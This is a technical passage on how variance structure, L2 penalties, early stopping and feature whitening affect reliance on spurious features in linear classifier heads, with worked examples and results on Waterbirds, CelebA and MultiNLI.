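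For the four points (±1, ±5) with a majority share of 90%, the core coordinate has variance 1, the background coordinate has variance 25, and their covariance is 0.8 × 5 = 4. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are about 25.6 and 0.35. The eigenvector for the larger eigenvalue is about (0.16, 0.99), which is nearly parallel to the background axis.

### What a score costs

Whitened coordinates divide each direction by its standard deviation, and the weights change to match:

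zₖ = (uₖ·x)/√λₖ, vₖ = √λₖ (uₖ·w).

The square roots cancel in the product vₖzₖ, so the score w·x equals v·z. They do not cancel in the norm. Since uₖ·w = vₖ/√λₖ, the maximum-margin problem becomes

minimise Σ vₖ²/λₖ subject to yᵢ(v·zᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point i.

Directions with zero variance drop out, because a weight along them adds norm without changing any training score.

Each zₖ has variance 1, so vₖ² is the variance that direction k adds to the scores. On the four points, one unit of score variance requires 1/25.6, or 0.04, of squared norm along the background-like direction and 1/0.35, or 2.8, along the other. The maximum-margin head on these points still does not use the background, but the difference in required norm matters once noise features let the head fit the minority in another way.

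An L2 penalty has the same effect. In whitened coordinates, τ‖w‖² is τ Σ vₖ²/λₖ, so it penalizes a given vₖ less when the variance λₖ is larger. Pezeshki and colleagues had found the same expression in their analysis of gradient starvation.

Early stopping also favours these directions. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula for gradient descent on the squared loss. If the weights start at zero, the weight along direction k reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−λₖt) of its final value by time t. At t = 0.1 on the four points, this fraction is 92% for the background-like direction and 3% for the other. At that time the background contributes 0.70 to a majority score and the core coordinate contributes 0.06, so the head misclassifies every minority example, even though the final weight on the background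 is zero.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition for a network with separate core and spurious parts. At the start of training, the spurious part grows faster if and only if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the majority share. At a majority share of 95%, the spurious feature needs to be only about 11% stronger.

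Holstege and colleagues measure how far a head relies on large-variance directions by its Rayleigh quotient,

(w·Σ̂w)/‖w‖²,

which is the variance of the head's scores divided by its squared norm. They call a head simpler if this number is larger. It cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue. On the four points, it is 1 for a head that uses only the core coordinate and 25 for one that uses only the background.

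### When the two features always agree

Suppose the training data contain only the majority points (1, 5) and (−1, −5). The maximum-margin head is w = (1, 5)/26. For each point, the score times the label is 1/26 + 25/26 = 1, so the spurious feature supplies about 96% of the total. If the background of a new example disagrees with its label, the product is 1/26 − 25/26 = −24/26, and the head misclassifies the example.

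Whitening cannot help here. The two features are perfectly correlated, so the data vary along only one direction, with variance 26. Whitening rescales that direction to variance 1, but the maximum-margin head, written in the original coordinates, is still (1, 5)/26. Standardisation, which scales each coordinate separately to variance 1, would give the two features equal influence, and a new minority example would then score zero. The training data contain no minority examples, so nothing in them distinguishes the core feature from the spurious one.

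### The penalty in regression

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analysed the effect of the penalty in ridge regression, which is linear regression with an added L2 term λ‖w‖². In their model, the label depends only on the core feature and noise, and the spurious feature is correlated with the core feature. To measure reliance on the spurious feature, they replaced an example's core feature with an independent draw, kept its spurious feature, and computed the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Any remaining covariance must come through the spurious feature.

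With no penalty and enough examples, this covariance is zero on average, because the regression recovers the true weights apart from errors caused by label noise. A penalty generally makes it positive. A two-feature version with unlimited data shows the size of the effect. Let the label equal a core feature of variance 1, and let the spurious feature have standard deviation B and correlation 0.8 with the core feature. The table gives the core weight and the spurious contribution, which is the spurious weight times B.

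| Penalty λ | Core, B = 1 | Spurious, B = 1 | Core, B = 5 | Spurious, B = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

The label does not depend on the larger spurious feature, but at λ = 1 that feature contributes twice as much as the core feature. If we whiten the features first, the penalty shrinks every direction by the same factor. The core weight at λ = 1 is then 0.5, and the spurious weight is zero for either value of B.

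Bombari and Mondelli proved an upper bound on the covariance. The bound grows with the largest eigenvalue of the spurious feature's covariance matrix and falls as more of the spurious feature's variation becomes independent of the core feature. They tested the role of the eigenvalue on CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks, with the background as the spurious feature. The more they whitened the backgrounds before fitting the regression, the less the model relied on them. Whitening also raised the test loss on photographs from the training distribution, because the background helps predict the label there.

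They also proved that if the core features are already uncorrelated with equal variance and there are many more examples than features, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where a larger penalty still increases reliance on the spurious feature. Choosing the penalty by average validation accuracy may therefore favour heads that use the spurious feature, although the theorem covers only regression.

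Their last result is that when the number of random features grows faster than the number of examples, unpenalized regression on them makes the same predictions as ridge regression on the original inputs with a positive penalty. The size of this hidden penalty depends on how non-linear the random features are. With 800 input coordinates and 2,000 examples, it was about 0.05 for tanh, and the model relied on the spurious feature. For a nearly linear function it was about 0.005, and the reliance almost disappeared.

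### What whitening guarantees

Whitening a data set and then fitting a maximum-margin head replaces Σ vₖ²/λₖ with Σ vₖ², so a given vₖ adds the same amount to the sum in every direction. Holstege and colleagues analysed this head in Sagawa and colleagues' model with noise coordinates. In their version, the core and spurious coordinates both have noise of standard deviation σ, the spurious coordinate is then multiplied by γ, and there are q noise coordinates. Let ρ be the correlation between y and a, and let ζ = 1 + σ².

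Their Theorem 1 lets n and q grow together, with q/n approaching a constant ψ above 1, and assumes equal class sizes. The weights of the whitened maximum-margin head then converge to

w_core = (ζ − ρ²)/(ζ² − ρ²), w_spu = ρσ²/(γ(ζ² − ρ²)).

For σ = 0.1, ρ = 0.8 (a majority share of 90%) and γ = 5, the core weight is 0.37/0.3801, or about 0.97. The spurious weight is about 0.004 and contributes 0.02 to the score. Doubling γ halves the spurious weight and leaves its contribution unchanged.

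The proof uses the fact that, with more features than examples, whitening makes the centred training examples almost perpendicular and equal in length. The maximum-margin head is then proportional to the sum of the vectors yᵢzᵢ and gives every training example a score of exactly 1. In the original coordinates, it is the smallest-norm head that does so. Its core and spurious weights converge to those of an ordinary regression of the label on the two features with unlimited data.

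The theorem holds σ²_noise fixed while n grows without limit, and this matters at realistic sizes. Holstege and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 1,000 examples, about 2,000 features and σ²_noise = 400. At these values, the expression in their proof, before they take the limit, gives a core contribution of about 0.64 and a spurious one of about 0.28 with whitening. Without whitening, the formula for normal noise from the discussion of the maximum margin gives about 0.58 and 0.40. By these calculations, whitening cuts the error on new minority examples from about 21% to about 7%. In their simulations, the whitened head also did much better than the ordinary one when there were more noise features than examples, and was nearly perfect when there were fewer.

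### The link to uniform margins

Whitening also tends to even out the scores of the training examples. If mᵢ is an example's score on its correct side, then for centred data

w·Σ̂w = (1/(n − 1)) Σ mᵢ².

The left-hand side is the squared norm of the head in whitened coordinates. The whitened maximum-margin head therefore minimises the sum of squared scores while keeping each score at 1 or more, so large scores on majority examples now increase the quantity being minimised. If some head gives every example a score of 1, the whitened problem selects such a head. Puli and colleagues had argued for uniform margins. Holstege and colleagues used their theorem to show that the whitened head uses only the core feature when that feature equals the label exactly and there are fewer features than examples.

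Because of this link, whitening shares the limits of uniform margins. In Puli's model, the whitened head still relies more on the spurious feature than on the core one once there are enough noise features per example. Noise in the core feature also increases reliance on the spurious feature. In Theorem 1 with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the core contribution falls to 0.40 and the spurious one rises to 0.24.

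Holstege and colleagues show that for a linear head, with centred data and a target of zero, spectral decoupling (a penalty on squared outputs) is equivalent to logistic regression with an L2 penalty on whitened features.

### Estimating the covariance

Whitening divides by standard deviations estimated from the training data, and some of these estimates can be far too small. When the numbers of features and examples are similar, the training data barely vary in some directions, while new examples vary in them by an ordinary amount. Dividing by the tiny estimates then turns ordinary noise in new examples into very large values.

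Theorem 1 shows that the noise features add a random amount to a new example's score, with variance σ²w_core/(ψ − 1) in the limit. For σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.10 with twice as many noise features as examples, but 0.99 with only 1% more. New minority examples have an average score of 0.95, so the head would misclassify about 17% of them when the standard deviation is 0.99.

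Holstege and colleagues therefore use a shrinkage estimate of the covariance, which keeps the sample eigenvectors and adjusts each eigenvalue to correct for sampling error. This made little difference on real encoders. Average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA was higher with shrinkage, but the difference was not statistically significant. On MultiNLI, the shrinkage and sample covariances were nearly identical because the dataset has far more examples than features.

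### Tests on real encoders

For the main tests, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI. They then froze the encoders and fitted heads with an L2 penalty on the training examples. They weighted the classes equally on the image benchmarks and chose the penalty by class-balanced validation accuracy, so no step used group labels. They required every head to converge, so these results test penalised heads at their optimum, whereas Hill and colleagues trained their heads for 20 passes.

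On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardisation. It also gave a significant gain on CelebA, but made no detectable difference on MultiNLI.

Standardisation was about 10 points worse than no preprocessing on Waterbirds. It falls short of whitening partly because it does not remove correlations between features. If five features carry the same background signal, each has variance 1 after standardisation, but the direction they share still has variance 5. Whitening reduces that variance to 1.

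The variance measurements fit the theory. In all three sets of features, a few directions held most of the variance. Heads fitted without preprocessing had high Rayleigh quotients, and whitening lowered them sharply. On MultiNLI, however, whitening lowered the quotient without improving performance on the worst group. It evidently moved the head away from directions that were not especially harmful. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense, and that a classifier may need them to recognise entailment.

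They repeated the comparison with a vision transformer pretrained by DINO and with DeBERTa-v3, a newer language model than BERT, using three runs each. The results were similar, except that standardisation did as well as whitening on CelebA. They fine-tuned these encoders on each benchmark too, so the tests do not show how whitening affects heads on encoders that were never trained on the task.

### Combining whitening with other methods

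Whitening helped less when a method had already corrected the head. Holstege and colleagues added it to the group-balanced heads of Kirichenko and colleagues, to automatic feature reweighting, and to NeuronTune, which removes features that take larger values on misclassified examples. On Waterbirds, whitening gave higher worst-group accuracy than both alternatives for the first two methods, but for NeuronTune it beat only standardisation. Most differences on the other benchmarks were not significant, and whitening lowered NeuronTune's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points. These methods' heads usually had low Rayleigh quotients before whitening.

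The gain for group-balanced heads on Waterbirds comes from an unusually hard setting. The validation set has only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced draw contains 52 images, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues had about 500. Holstege and colleagues also used an L2 penalty instead of the L1 penalty that had helped in the original experiments, so whitening may partly make up for the missing L1 penalty.

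### Is the large direction the spurious one?

Whitening helps against spurious features only if they lie along high-variance directions, an assumption Holstege and colleagues list as a limitation. Fine-tuning on the label should also increase the variance of the core feature. Chaudhuri and colleagues fitted balanced heads on only the four highest-variance directions, and these heads did well on Waterbirds. Those directions therefore contain information about the bird as well as the background, so variance alone does not distinguish the two.

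*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives an example in which favouring the strong feature helps. The Muon optimiser equalises the strength of each weight update across directions, so a network learns strong and weak features at about the same rate, whereas plain stochastic gradient descent learns the strong ones first. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, adding to each image one bright pixel whose position identified the digit, and then tested it on digits without the pixel.

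When the pixel was faint, the digit was the stronger feature, and gradient descent reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better. Linear probes could read both features from the last hidden layer throughout training with either optimiser, so the networks differed in how much their outputs used each feature. The same reversal appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. These experiments changed the optimiser of a whole network, so they are indirect evidence about whitening a head's features. *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) similarly concludes that when updates are rescaled by a power of the covariance matrix, the right rescaling depends on whether the spurious features lie in high- or low-variance directions.

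Whitening can also reduce accuracy on data like the training data. Wadia and colleagues proved that, for a wide class of models trained by gradient descent, the training inputs influence predictions only through the inner products between examples. Whitening removes some of this information, and when there are at least as many features as examples, it makes all training examples equally dissimilar. They tested linear models on 512 features from an untrained convolutional network, which they compared to training the last layer of a deep network. The models trained faster on whitened features, but their best test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was always lower than on unwhitened features. They expected whitening to do little harm when examples far outnumber features, and thought that regularising it could largely avoid the harm.

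Holstege and colleagues reply that the information lost in whitening favours simple features, so losing it can help when the test distribution changes. Wadia and colleagues tested on the training distribution, while the benchmark results for whitening are worst-group and equal-group accuracies, which give minority groups far more weight than they have in training.

The evidence for whitening is less favourable for text. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) found that whitening sentence embeddings from language models consistently made them worse for classification, sometimes by a large margin, although it improved some models' performance on sentence similarity. Those tests did not involve spurious features. These results and the absence of a gain on MultiNLI suggest testing whitening on each text encoder and task before relying on it.
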